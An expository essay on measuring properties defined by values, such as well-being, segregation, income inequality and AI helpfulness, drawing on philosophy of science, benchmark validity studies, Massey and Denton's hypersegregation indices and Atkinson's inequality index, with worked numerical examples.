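# Measuring Properties That Are Defined by What Is Good

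## Every evaluation needs a standard of value and something observable

Governments publish figures on well-being, health agencies estimate how much disease a population suffers, and companies that build language models report how helpful or how politically neutral their models are. Nobody can define these properties without saying something about what is good. A definition of well-being needs some view of what makes a life go well, and a definition of fairness needs some view of what people owe one another. People still want numbers for these properties to help them make ordinary decisions, such as when a town has two applicants but money for only one care programme.

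An evaluation needs a standard and an indicator. The standard states what counts as good or bad in the thing being evaluated and how much weight each part gets. The indicator, or proxy, is an observable quantity used as evidence of how far the thing meets the standard. The textbook chapter *Scale reliability and validity* gives an example in which researchers gauge the morale of a firm's employees by watching whether they smile at each other and make jokes. The smiles and jokes are the indicator. The standard, which the researchers may never have written down, is roughly that good morale means good cheer among colleagues. A manager who thinks morale is pride in the work would have no reason to use this indicator.

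### Thick concepts

Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates. The label comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists cruel, courageous, tactful and selfish among the examples. When we call an act selfish, we criticize it, and we also say that the person put herself ahead of others to a significant degree. "Bad" is thin by comparison, because it evaluates an act but describes almost nothing about it. "Square", "gold" and "wombat" are purely descriptive.

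Philosophers of science often cite a definition from Anderson (2002), in *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence*, and Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025), in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*, quote it in full. Elizabeth Anderson sets three conditions:

- Empirical facts guide the application of the concept.
- The concept licenses normative inferences, that is, conclusions about what is good or what someone should do.
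- Interests and values guide its extension (the set of things it covers), so that those things belong together because of how they bear on something people care about.

A care home resident's sleep, pain and visitors all bear on whether she is doing well, and anyone who ignored them would be misusing the term "well-being". If her well-being has dropped since the spring, the staff have a reason to act, without anyone having to add that well-being is worth having. A good night's sleep, a friend down the corridor and the freedom to choose when to get up have no physical feature in common. They all count toward her well-being because each is good for her, and someone with no idea of what is good for people could not say what else counts.

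Length also depends on facts, but the fact that a table is two metres long gives nobody a reason to act until someone adds a purpose, such as getting it through a door. Two-metre objects are grouped together because they match when laid side by side, whatever anyone values. Lengths also add when two rods are put end to end, but there is no similar rule for adding friendship to sleep. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) contrasts the arithmetic of length with attributes such as fairness and alignment, where the theoretical basis for combining scores, or even ranking systems, can be tenuous.

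This dependence on values is separate from vagueness. In *A Theory of Measurement*, Cartwright and Bradburn describe what they call Ballung concepts, after a German word for congestion. These concepts, which include human welfare and poverty, group loosely related features, with blurred edges and often no common core. But botanists also sort plants by family resemblance, and they do so without judging the plants good or bad. A precise definition can also depend on values. Cartwright and Bradburn point out that anyone who measures poverty has to choose between an absolute and a relative concept, and between counting people and counting households. A statistician who draws the line at some fraction of the median income removes the vagueness, but she also decides that falling behind one's neighbours is part of what is bad about being poor.

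A mixed claim is an empirical claim in which the definition of at least one variable rests on a value judgement. An example is the claim that one care programme does more for residents' well-being than another. Evidence can support or undermine this claim, but philosophers dispute whether values enter only through the definition or also play a part in the testing.

### From a word to a score

Turning a word like "well-being" into a number is a problem political scientists have long had with "democracy". They use a scheme from *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) with four levels: background concept, systematized concept, indicators and scores. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. Adcock and Collier use "indicator" for both the observable variable and the procedure that records it, but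 Wallach and colleagues use it only for the variable and call the procedure a measurement instrument. The care home example illustrates the steps.

The background concept is the loose range of meanings that a word has in ordinary use. If you ask residents, their children and the nurses what it means to do well in the home, they will mention cheerfulness, freedom from pain, company, dignity and a say over one's own day. Some of these conflict. A resident who insists on making her own tea has more say over her day, but she may scald her hand.

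A systematized concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range for a particular measurement. Suppose the managers choose two components, mood and autonomy (how far residents decide things for themselves), and give them equal weight. They have now written down a standard, under which pain, company and dignity count only so far as they affect mood or autonomy. According to Wallach and colleagues, this step is complete only when the definition reaches observable things, so the managers also name two indicators, the mood that residents report each evening from 0 to 10 and the number of daily decisions, out of ten, that residents make for themselves. This step also includes the rule for combining the two.

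The instrument is the procedure for producing scores. It has to specify who asks the evening question and how it is worded, who fills in the list of decisions, and what to do about residents with dementia who cannot answer. In AI evaluation, the instrument may be a set of guidelines for human annotators or a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Applying the instrument to particular residents in particular weeks gives the scores, say 6.2 for the east wing and 5.8 for the west. In Adcock and Collier's scheme, surprising scores may also lead people to refine the instrument, change the definition or rethink the background concept.

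The scheme helps identify what is in dispute when someone objects to the 6.2. A daughter who complains that the managers left out company is disputing the systematized concept. A nurse who has noticed that residents claim to be happier when the manager asks is disputing the instrument. Wallach and colleagues call these conceptual and operational debates. They want the definition on paper partly so that more people can join the conceptual ones, since most people can read a definition but few can inspect a classifier. Their running example is text that demeans social groups, which an evaluator might define through a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. People with disabilities might raise the conceptual objection that the list omits the habit of calling them "inspirational". A bug that drops one pattern from the total would be an operational problem.

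American sociologists took decades to follow the same path with "segregation", as Risjord and colleagues recount. In 1928 Thomas Woofter drew two maps of each city he studied, one blocking out the areas where Black residents were a majority and the other with a dot for every 100 Black residents. Later scholars would say he was mapping evenness and concentration, but Woofter used one word for both. In the late 1980s Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton analysed 20 competing indices, found that they fell into five statistical groups, and defined a dimension of segregation for each. This analysis did not settle which dimensions to count, because Massey and Denton could still have left one out. When they argued for counting centralization, the tendency of a group to live near the urban core, they pointed to the old and substandard housing there. Risjord and colleagues plausibly read this as a judgement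 about what is bad about segregation.

AI evaluators often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. The tests' designers defined stereotypes only broadly, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalization about a group counts as one. According to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), some evaluators adopt the label "helpfulness" from model developers as if its meaning were obvious.

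For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers read 445 articles introducing benchmarks (standard tests) for language models, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", to be contested. About 59 per cent of the benchmarks therefore had a contested definition or none. This figure is uncertain because, where two reviewers read the same article, their agreement over the whole questionnaire averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

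*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further and calls many benchmarks largely useless because they lack construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is meant to measure. This criticism is hard to dispute for the benchmarks that don't define their concept. A contested definition is a lesser fault if the designers state it, because readers can then see what they disagree with.

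Writing the definition down is hard. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric by two methods, and made a third version themselves from published research. An expert on hateful content gave all three the lowest mark for clarity, 1 out of 5. One expert's marks are weak evidence, and the third version may have lost something when it was converted to the required format, but the result is a reason not to assume that the literature already contains a clear definition.

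### Disagreement that data cannot settle

Suppose an evaluator publishes a score M for a care programme. Under the evaluator's standard the programme's true value is V2. A critic holds another standard, under which its true value is V1. The distance between the published score and the one the critic would call correct is

M − V1 = (V2 − V1) + bias + noise

Subtracting and adding V2 splits M − V1 into two parts, M − V2 and V2 − V1. M − V2 is the measurement error, the gap between the score and the true value under a fixed standard. It consists of bias, which shifts every reading in the same direction, and noise, which varies from reading to reading and averages out to zero. V2 − V1 is the specification disagreement, which is about the standard and would remain even if every fact were known.

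More data reduces noise but not bias. If the readings are independent, the typical error from noise in their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so quadrupling the number of residents halves it. *Scale reliability and validity* describes a weighing scale that always shows ten pounds too little. A thousand weighings on it give a very steady wrong answer, and the remedy is to recalibrate the scale. Neither more data nor recalibration changes V2 − V1. A better instrument brings M closer to V2, which the critic considers the wrong value. If the bias happened to lean towards the critic's value, correcting it would even move M further from that value.

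Some apparent specification disagreements are really disagreements about predictions. The daughter may give autonomy a heavy weight because she predicts that residents who lose it will be depressed within a year, and a follow-up study could change her mind. The subtraction also requires V1 and V2 to be on a common scale. If two standards share no unit, we can at most compare the rankings they produce.

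Definitions of hate speech can set very different standards. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, an earlier paper by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), gives two: speech that promotes violence, and speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable social groups. A calmly worded essay against letting some minority vote is hate speech under the second definition but probably not under the first. Two flawless classifiers, one for each definition, would produce different rates of hate speech for the same million posts. Adding another million posts would measure that difference more precisely but not remove it.

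Scorers can disagree because they apply different standards, and evaluators can easily mistake this for error. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), researchers who test AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) have treated several kinds of scorer as interchangeable proxies for "success" that differ only in accuracy. But an agent can handle a task while breaking a policy, for example by arranging a refund that the shop's rules forbid. If one scorer passes that agent and another fails it, both may be accurate, and somebody still has to decide how much the broken rule matters.

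### Two care programmes

In an invented example, care programme P raises residents' mood by 4 points and lowers their autonomy by 1, while programme Q raises mood by 1 and autonomy by 3. Everyone accepts these four figures. If w is the weight on mood and 1 − w the weight on autonomy, then P scores 4w − (1 − w), or 5w − 1, and Q scores w + 3(1 − w), or 3 − 2w.

| Weight on mood | Programme P | Programme Q | Higher score |
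|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Q |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 1.86 | 1.86 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | P |

The ranking of the two programmes changes where 5w − 1 equals 3 − 2w, at a mood weight of 4/7, or about 0.57. Two people with weights of 0.6 and 0.9 would calculate different scores but still pick the same programme. People with weights of 0.55 and 0.6 would pick different programmes, even though their weights are much closer.

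Suppose the evaluator gives mood a weight of 0.8 and the critic gives it 0.5. Programme P then scores 3.0 by the evaluator's standard (V2) and 1.5 by the critic's (V1). Suppose also that the staff record the change in mood half a point too high, which adds 0.4 after weighting, and that chance adds another 0.3 because the trial is small. The published score is 3.7, which is 2.2 too high by the critic's standard. A much larger trial would remove nearly all of the 0.3, and outside interviewers who record mood correctly would remove the 0.4. The remaining 1.5 is the difference between the two standards, and no further observation of the residents will reduce it. For programme Q, the same difference in weights makes the evaluator's score 0.6 too low by the critic's standard, even with perfect instruments.

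Equal weights are not neutral, because they mean nothing until someone has fixed the units. If autonomy is recorded on a scale with ten times as many points, its changes become −10 and +30, and equal weights give P a score of −3 and Q a score of 15.5. The mood weight at which P and Q tie moves to about 0.93, even though nothing in the residents' lives has changed.

If one programme did better on both mood and autonomy, it would rank first under any positive weights. Some standards don't use weights at all. For example, a family that refuses any programme under which residents lose autonomy will turn down P however much it improves their mood.

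## Whether the value judgement can be separated from the measurement

A mixed claim, such as that one care programme does more for residents' well-being than another, depends on a value judgement. Philosophers of science disagree about how much of a study that judgement affects. Some hold that researchers can state it at the outset and then test the claim like any other. Others hold that researchers must rely on it at so many points in a study that they cannot confine it to the definition.

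### Nagel's two kinds of value judgement

Ernest Nagel made the classic case for separation in *The Structure of Science* (1961), replying to critics who thought that social scientists could not describe human conduct without judging it. One of them, Leo Strauss, had argued that a factual account of a concentration camp that avoided the word "cruelty" would read as satire. Nagel accepted that words like "cruel" usually convey disapproval, but he replied that people use "value judgement" in two senses. A characterizing judgement estimates how far a case shows some recognized condition, while an appraising judgement expresses approval or disapproval. Later writers often say "estimating" instead of "characterizing".

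Nagel's example is anaemia. A physiologist who concludes that an animal is anaemic has compared its red blood cell count with a standard that is slightly vague, because the normal number varies with age and altitude. She can make the diagnosis without thinking that anaemia is bad for the animal, but she cannot consistently deplore the animal's anaemia unless she has first established that it is anaemic. Nagel thought the same held for a sociologist who calls a religious group's attitude to its gods mercenary. The sociologist may well disapprove of the attitude, but does not have to in order to reach the finding.

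Anaemia is an easy case because physiologists largely agree on what it is. Well-being has no widely agreed definition, so a researcher has to choose one before she can estimate the well-being of a care home's residents.

Followers of Nagel can put the definition into an "if" clause. Anna Alexandrova describes this strategy in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018) in order to oppose it. The strategy involves a thick concept T, a causal or correlational claim C, and an operationalization O, which defines T by something researchers can measure. Under this strategy, scientists may investigate "if T is operationalized as O, then C", but not C on its own.

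The evaluator, who gives mood a weight of 0.8, says that care programme P does more for well-being than programme Q. The critic, who gives mood a weight of 0.5, denies this. Both can accept that P does more for well-being if well-being is 0.8 mood and 0.2 autonomy, and new evidence about the residents would count for or against that conditional statement in the same way for both. But the town still has to fund one programme, and the statement gives it a reason to choose P only if it accepts those weights.

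### Which definition goes after the "if"

Alexandrova introduced the term "mixed claim" and applied it to causal and statistical hypotheses. The value judgement in the definition may be moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for the person herself). A preference for simple or coherent theories does not make a claim mixed. One of Alexandrova's examples is the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. This claim is mixed whether the psychologist who reports it chose her questionnaire because she thinks satisfaction with life is what matters or took it over from the founders of her research programme without much thought. Psychology alone has three definitions of well-being: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life overall, and flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning.

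Alexandrova argues that the conditional strategy only moves the value judgement to a less appropriate stage, because someone still has to choose O. She considers and rejects three ways of choosing O that might keep the scientist's own values out. Peters (2020) defends all three in *Values in science*.

Researchers might adopt the definition held by the people they study. Alexandrova objects that people in the same community disagree about well-being, and that any rule for resolving their disagreement is itself normative. Peters answers that researchers could use the majority's definition or report how many people hold each one. The objection still applies to using the majority's definition, since someone has to decide that the majority should prevail, and whether to ask the residents or the families who pay. Researchers can avoid the objection by reporting how many people hold each definition.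 If seven residents in ten gave mood a weight above 4/7, it would be a fact that P does better by the standards of seven in ten. But the researchers would no longer have a single well-being score to report.

Another option is to test the claim under every definition. Alexandrova points out that there are many more than the three from psychology, since other traditions have identified well-being with knowledge of God or with a meditative state. Nobody can test them all, and any shortlist reflects a view about which are plausible. Peters suggests that a researcher might pick a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet, out of a purely scientific wish to be thorough. This is unconvincing, because nobody has studied well-being as the number of hats a person owns either, and researchers ignore that definition because it is absurd as an account of a good life. Peters's better answer,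 taken from Nagel, is that scientists in every field choose what to study partly by their values and can still test it properly. A value judgement can determine which conditional claim a researcher tests without affecting whether the claim is true.

The third option is a division of labour in which philosophers or elected decision-makers supply the values and scientists supply the facts. Alexandrova objects that value questions keep arising during a study. Researchers who define well-being as authentic happiness must decide what counts as authentic, and economists who define it through preferences must decide which preferences are sound enough to count. In the care home, someone counting residents' own decisions must settle whether choosing between two cardigans laid out by a nurse is one.

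Alexandrova puts more weight on the objection that the division wastes what scientists have learned about values from studying facts. Developmental psychologists believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know how institutions harm orphans. Peters replies that philosophers and decision-makers who ignored such knowledge would be doing their jobs badly. This seems right, since experts can inform a decision that someone else makes, but it doesn't resolve the cardigan example.

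Holroyd (2023), in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, discusses a version of the cardigan problem that he credits to Ludwig (2016). A sociologist who asks whether religious people have more friends has to define "religiosity" and "friend", then the words in those definitions, and so on. Holroyd answers that stating the main definitions is worthwhile even if some value judgements remain further down, and that a finding can carry several conditions at once. A researcher could in principle add a condition about cardigans, but no one lists every such choice in practice. Nagel said that asking social scientists to state all their value assumptions verged on "a counsel of perfection", because people are unaware of many of them. He relied on criticism from investigators with other values to reveal the rest.

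Value judgements can also affect which evidence researchers collect. Alexandrova takes an example from Elizabeth Anderson's work on divorce. Researchers who see divorce only as a loss will look for shock and loneliness soon afterwards, while those who also see it as a transformation have a reason to follow people for years. A short study cannot detect growth that comes later. Anderson holds in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004) that values guide research illegitimately when they drive it to a predetermined conclusion. The long study is legitimate by this criterion because it could also find that people never recover.

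Holroyd distinguishes the question of whether scientists should state their findings conditionally from the question of whether doing so would make science value-free. He reads Nagel as answering yes to both and Alexandrova as answering no to both. He himself answers yes to the first and no to the second. Suppose an economist measures class by asking people which class they belong to, and finds that class correlates strongly with lifetime saving. She should state how she measured class, because otherwise a colleague who thinks of class as occupation may misapply the result. But if she chose that measure partly out of respect for how people see themselves, her values still shaped the finding.

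Holroyd's position is the most defensible of the three. Peters could still object that defining the concepts comes before science and is not part of it, but he admits that this depends on what one means by "science".

### Imposition and inattention

Alexandrova names two dangers of mixed claims. Imposition occurs when scientists build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Her example is a proposal by economists to measure national well-being only by the balance of positive and negative emotions. Citizens who think a nation's well-being also includes mutual trust or justice could fairly object. Inattention occurs when scientists fail to notice the value judgements they are making. She reports that a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

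Peters argues that the conditional form already deals with both. It does help with inattention, since a researcher who writes "if well-being is life satisfaction" in her conclusions has noticed her assumption and shown it to the reader. But it only helps if researchers use it, and Peters agrees that many still don't state their definitions.

His argument about imposition is weaker. He says that scientists who never claim that their definition is the best one cannot impose it on anyone. But suppose researchers publish results only for a definition that gives mood a weight of 0.8, and the town funds programme P because those are the only results it has. Residents who care more about autonomy then have to live with P, although no researcher claimed that mood matters most. Peters anticipates a similar case. He writes that if a small scientific elite studied only an obscure theory of well-being,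 people could criticize the arrangement on moral grounds, but the results might still be perfectly objective. That may be true, but the residents still have a good complaint. Alexandrova's remedy is to expose the definitions to public scrutiny.

Peters also denies that mixed claims involve values in any special way. On his view, a scientist who defines well-being as life satisfaction has simply chosen life satisfaction as her topic. He overlooks that when she reports a rise in "well-being", and not just in life satisfaction, she is also telling readers that people's lives got better.

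### Definitions and evidence in the study of segregation

Risjord and colleagues defend a narrower separation. They agree that a thick concept cannot be split into a descriptive part and an evaluative part, but they argue that mixed claims can still be tested without appeal to the values in the concept. Values help to shape the definition, which settles what would make a claim true, but they have no proper role in the evidence that an indicator provides. Risjord and colleagues reject what they call the blending intuition, which holds that anyone who justifies a mixed claim must appeal to the concept's values because the concept cannot be split. If that were right, they argue, people with different values would end up with different bodies of scientific results, and each side could dismiss unwelcome findings as "fake news".

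Their case study is hypersegregation in American cities. In *The dimensions of residential segregation* (1988), Massey and Denton selected one index for each of their five dimensions of segregation. Besides centralization, these are evenness (how far two groups are spread across neighbourhoods in the same proportions), exposure (how far they share neighbourhoods), concentration (how little space a group occupies) and clustering (how far its neighbourhoods adjoin one another).

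For evenness they used the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |xᵢ/X − yᵢ/Y|

Here xᵢ is the number of Black residents in neighbourhood i and X is their number in the whole metropolitan area, while yᵢ and Y are the same figures for white residents. The sum runs over all neighbourhoods. Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods, and 80 of its 100 Black residents and 200 of its 1,000 white residents live in the eastern one. Then D is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|), or 0.6, which means that 60 per cent of the Black residents would have to move west for the two groups to be spread in the same way.

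The isolation index, which Massey and Denton's successors use to measure exposure, is the Black share of the population in the average Black resident's neighbourhood. In this town it is only about 0.23, because white residents outnumber Black residents in both neighbourhoods.

Massey and Denton, in *Hypersegregation in U.S. Metropolitan Areas* (1989), argued that researchers who looked only at evenness and exposure were understating Black segregation. They called a group hypersegregated if it scored at least 0.6 on at least four of the five dimensions of segregation. They counted dimensions on the grounds that the harms of each kind of segregation compound one another, so their definition rests on a value judgement, as Risjord and colleagues readily accept. One dimension can't be used as a proxy for the rest, because cities with high concentration and centralization tend to score relatively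 low on the other three, according to *Death by Segregation*.

Wilkes and Iceland (2004), in *Hypersegregation in the twenty-first century*, applied the definition to Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American residents in the 2000 census. They calculated 19 of the 20 indices to spot results that depended on a particular index, then chose one per dimension. They found Black residents hypersegregated from white residents in 29 metropolitan areas, six of which scored above 0.6 on all five dimensions. Hispanic residents were hypersegregated in two areas, and Asian and Native American residents in none.

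Risjord and colleagues look for values at three points in Wilkes and Iceland's work on hypersegregation: the choice of indices, the census counts and the calculation. Wilkes and Iceland chose their indices on the basis of earlier research and ease of interpretation. The census takers were not using the concept of hypersegregation, and the calculation was just arithmetic. Risjord and colleagues also argue that the values behind "hypersegregation" would make no difference if they favoured the same choices as the evidence did, and would make the results worse if they favoured less reliable ones.

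### Testing the cut-off and the choice of index

*A Research Note on Trends in Black Hypersegregation* (Massey and Tannen 2015) lists 21 metropolitan areas as hypersegregated in 2010 and gives all five scores for each, on a scale from 0 to 100. By those scores, three areas do not meet the definition, which leaves 18. Kansas City and Winston-Salem reach 60 on only two dimensions, and Mobile on only three. Someone who thought segregation harmless could find the same discrepancy and would get the same count. This is good evidence for Risjord and colleagues, because it shows that people with opposed values can correct a mixed claim by the same means.

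Raising the cut-off changes the count considerably. The figures below come from recounting Massey and Tannen's scores.

| Minimum score | Areas reaching it on at least four dimensions | Areas reaching it on all five |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | 8 |
| 65 | 10 | 2 |
| 70 | 6 | 1 |

Baltimore is one of the eight areas that reach 60 on every dimension. With a cut-off of 65, it qualifies on only two dimensions and no longer counts as hypersegregated, while Gadsden, Alabama, which is not one of the eight, still counts.

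The argument about compounding harms is a reason to count several dimensions, but not to put the line at 60. There is a partial historical reason for choosing 60. According to the National Academies' *America Becoming* (2001), European ethnic groups in the United States rarely had dissimilarity scores above 60, while by the middle of the twentieth century Black residents had them virtually everywhere. A score of 60 therefore marks a level of unevenness that most other groups never experienced. This doesn't show that harm begins at 60, or that 60 is the right line for the other four indices. All 21 areas on the 2010 list exceed 60 on centralization, but only ten do on isolation, so 60 may be much easier to reach on one index than on another. Among health researchers, the line is largely a convention. *Residential Segregation and Overweight/Obesity Among African-American Adults*, a review,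 lists several segregation measures and gives 0.60 or more as high for all of them.

None of this refutes Risjord and colleagues, who allow values in definitions and count the cut-off as part of the definition. The choice of index is harder for them, because they count indices as evidence. Physicists define temperature without mentioning any particular thermometer, so they can check two thermometers against it. Massey and Denton, by contrast, define high segregation by the reading on a chosen index, so the definition is incomplete until an index is chosen. If one index of evenness gave a city 0.58 and another gave it 0.63, no independent quantity of evenness would show whether the city had really reached 0.6.

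The choice of segregation index can depend on values. In a city where 60 per cent of residents are Black and every neighbourhood has the same mix, the dissimilarity score is 0, but the isolation score for Black residents is 0.6, which counts as high. A researcher could correct the isolation index for the group's share P of the city's population by using (isolation − P)/(1 − P), which here gives 0. Someone who thinks isolation is harmful because Black residents have few white neighbours would prefer the uncorrected index. Someone who objects only to separation beyond what the city's overall mix would produce would prefer the corrected one, and better census data would not resolve their disagreement.

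Researchers also have to decide how large a neighbourhood is. *Do measures matter?* compares several sizes across 231 metropolitan areas in 2000. Segregation scores were highest when a neighbourhood was the area within 500 metres of a point, and they fell as the area grew. The dissimilarity scores for different sizes correlated at 0.9 to 0.95, so the choice of size would change the ranking of cities only a little. But it could change how many cities count as highly segregated under a fixed cut-off. A researcher studying which children play together has reason to choose a smaller area than a researcher studying access to hospitals.

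Not every such choice involves a moral or political value. Massey and Tannen count 33 hypersegregated areas in 2000, while Wilkes and Iceland had found 29. The difference may arise because Massey and Tannen applied a single set of metropolitan areas to every census from 1970 to 2010 to make the decades comparable.

Risjord and colleagues could reply that the corrected and uncorrected isolation indices measure different concepts, so choosing between them is a matter of definition. That is reasonable, but they could say the same about any index whose selection depended on values. Their thesis would then hold partly because they classify such choices as definitional, and researchers could not assume that a decision was free of values just because they made it after writing down the definition.

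### What is still in dispute

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Alexandrova first considers a strict rule of impartiality, which forbids scientists from letting moral and political values determine whether they accept a hypothesis. She argues that mixed claims could never satisfy this rule, because a definition rules out some findings in advance. A psychologist who measures life satisfaction, for example, cannot discover that someone who constantly complains about his life is doing well.

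She therefore proposes a weaker rule. Once researchers have made all the value decisions about measures, methods and how much evidence to require, such values must have no further influence on whether they accept the hypothesis. Wilkes and Iceland's count could satisfy this rule, and Alexandrova thinks most advocates of impartiality have something like it in mind. So both sides can agree that, after those decisions, nobody may reject the figure of 29 because it is politically unwelcome.

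Alexandrova still disagrees with Risjord and colleagues about the choice of measures. She counts this choice as a value decision, whereas they hold that the values in a thick concept should not influence which indicators are chosen. Alexandrova is right when the indices respond to different harms, as the two isolation indices do, but Risjord and colleagues are right when two indices aim at the same thing and one is more reliable.

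They also disagree about how much impartial testing achieves. Risjord and colleagues hold that people who reject a definition may call the research irrelevant to their concerns and start their own, but may not reject its answer. Alexandrova replies that impartiality, even in the weaker form, does not protect against imposition, because it does not address whether the definition was fair to use.

A critic of Massey and Denton who thinks that living near the city centre is now an advantage might drop centralization and still require four high scores. Only eight of the 18 areas would then remain on the list. Boston would be removed, so she could accept all five of its scores and still deny that it belongs there.

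## How value judgements enter formulas for inequality and disease burden

Massey and Denton stated their value judgement in words, as a reason for counting several dimensions of segregation together. Economists who study inequality and statisticians who study disease have written such judgements into their formulas as numbers. Anyone who disagrees with a judgement can change the number, rerun the calculation on the same data and see whether the result changes.

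### Atkinson's index of inequality

The most widely used measure of income inequality is the Gini coefficient, which the statistician Corrado Gini devised in 1914. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. In 1920 the economist Hugh Dalton suggested that anyone who measures inequality should state the values involved. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, credits the economist Tony Atkinson with finally doing so half a century later. Aaberge et al. (2017) add that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969.

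Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, imagined an impartial judge who puts a value on a whole distribution of incomes. An income x contributes x^(1−ε)/(1−ε) to that value, or the logarithm of x if ε equals 1, where ε is the judge's aversion to inequality. When ε is above zero, an extra dollar contributes less the richer its recipient is.

The next step is to find the income y that the judge would consider just as good as the actual distribution if everyone received it. Atkinson called this the equally distributed equivalent income. For n people with incomes x₁ to xₙ, it satisfies

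y^(1−ε)/(1−ε) = (1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)/(1−ε)

Cancelling 1 − ε and taking the root gives

y = [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

The index I is the proportion by which y falls short of mean income m:

I = 1 − y/m

If the index is 0.2, the judge would accept losing a fifth of all income in return for an equal division of the rest. If ε is 0, y equals the mean and the index is 0 for every distribution, because this judge cares only about total income.

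Atkinson explained ε with a thought experiment about a leaky bucket. Someone takes a dollar from a richer person to give to a poorer one, but some of it leaks away. If the richer person has twice the poorer one's income, the judge approves the transfer as long as at least 2^(−ε) dollars arrive. The largest leak the judge accepts is 13 cents when ε is 0.2, 50 cents when ε is 1, and 75 cents when ε is 2.

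### Two distributions that change places

Group A has three people with incomes of 4, 13 and 13, and group B has three people with incomes of 6, 6 and 18. The mean income is 10 in both groups. When ε is 2, y is the harmonic mean of the incomes. For A, y is 3/(1/4 + 1/13 + 1/13), or 7.43, and the index is 0.257. For B, y is 7.71 and the index is 0.229.

| ε | Index for A | Index for B | More equal |
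|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.071 | A |
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.135 | A |
| 1.4 | 0.177 | 0.177 | Almost tied |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.229 | B |

The poorest person in the example is in A and the richest is in B. At low values of ε, the ranking follows the variance of incomes, which is 18 in A and 32 in B. As ε rises, the poorest person's income counts for more, and the index approaches 1 − (lowest income)/m, which is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

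The ranking changes at an ε of about 1.4, which means a tolerable leak of about 62 cents in the dollar. A judge who tolerates only a smaller leak must call A more equal, and one who tolerates a larger leak must choose B. The two judges agree on all six incomes, so this is purely a specification disagreement.

The Gini coefficient is 0.20 for A and 0.27 for B, which makes A more equal. Its formula has no parameter for the user to set, but it still contains a value judgement. As Creedy explains, it corresponds to a judge who weights incomes by rank, giving the highest income a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, and so on down to the lowest. With those weights, A scores 3×4 + 2×13 + 13 = 51 and B scores 3×6 + 2×6 + 18 = 48. In a group of three, an extra dollar for the poorest person counts three times as much as one for the richest, whether the gap between them is 2 or 200. Creedy suspects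 that many people who quote the Gini coefficient in public debate do not know that it weights incomes this way.

Atkinson's index is harder to explain to the public, because the same value can describe very different income gaps, depending on the inequality aversion parameter ε. Creedy converts index values into equivalent divisions of income between two people. An index of 0.25 means that one of them has 93 per cent of their joint income if ε is 0.5, but 84 per cent if ε is 0.9. An index value reported without ε is therefore close to meaningless.

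Some value judgements in the index also stay the same whatever the value of ε. Atkinson's index depends only on relative incomes, so doubling every income in A leaves the index unchanged, although the gap between the poorest person and the others grows from 9 to 18. Someone who objects to absolute gaps needs a different formula, because no value of ε reflects that view. The underlying welfare function also rises when only the richest person gains, and Creedy points out that some people would not consider this an improvement.

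### When every value of ε gives the same ranking

Some comparisons don't depend on ε. Economists find them with the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income held by the poorest 10 per cent of the population, the poorest 20 per cent and so on. In A the poorest third has 13 per cent of the income and the poorest two-thirds have 57 per cent. In B the figures are 20 and 40 per cent. The two curves cross, because B's is higher at one third and A's is higher at two-thirds.

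A third group, C, has incomes of 6, 11 and 13. Its poorest third has 20 per cent of the income and its poorest two-thirds have 57 per cent, so its curve is never below either of the others. Atkinson showed that when one curve is never below another and is above it somewhere, which economists call Lorenz dominance, the first distribution counts as more equal at every positive ε. The index for C is 0.024 at an ε of 0.5 and 0.103 at an ε of 2, lower than for A or B in both cases.

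This is because a single transfer turns either A or B into C. Moving 2 from someone in A with 13 to the person with 4 produces C, and so does moving 5 from the richest person in B to someone with 6. Anyone who thinks that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person reduces inequality, provided that the two don't change places, has to rank C as less unequal than A or B. That view, called the principle of transfers, is also a value judgement, though a widely shared one.

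For distributions with the same mean, Atkinson's result applies to every welfare function in which extra income counts for less the richer the recipient is, not just to those behind his own index. If two Lorenz curves cross, there are always two such functions that rank the distributions differently, but they need not both belong to Atkinson's family. For example, the Lorenz curve for incomes of 5, 10 and 15 crosses A's, yet Atkinson's index ranks these incomes as more equal than A at every positive ε. The Gini coefficient ranks them as less equal, at 0.22 compared with 0.20 for A. *More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 2008), written in 1973, examines what can still be compared when Lorenz curves cross.

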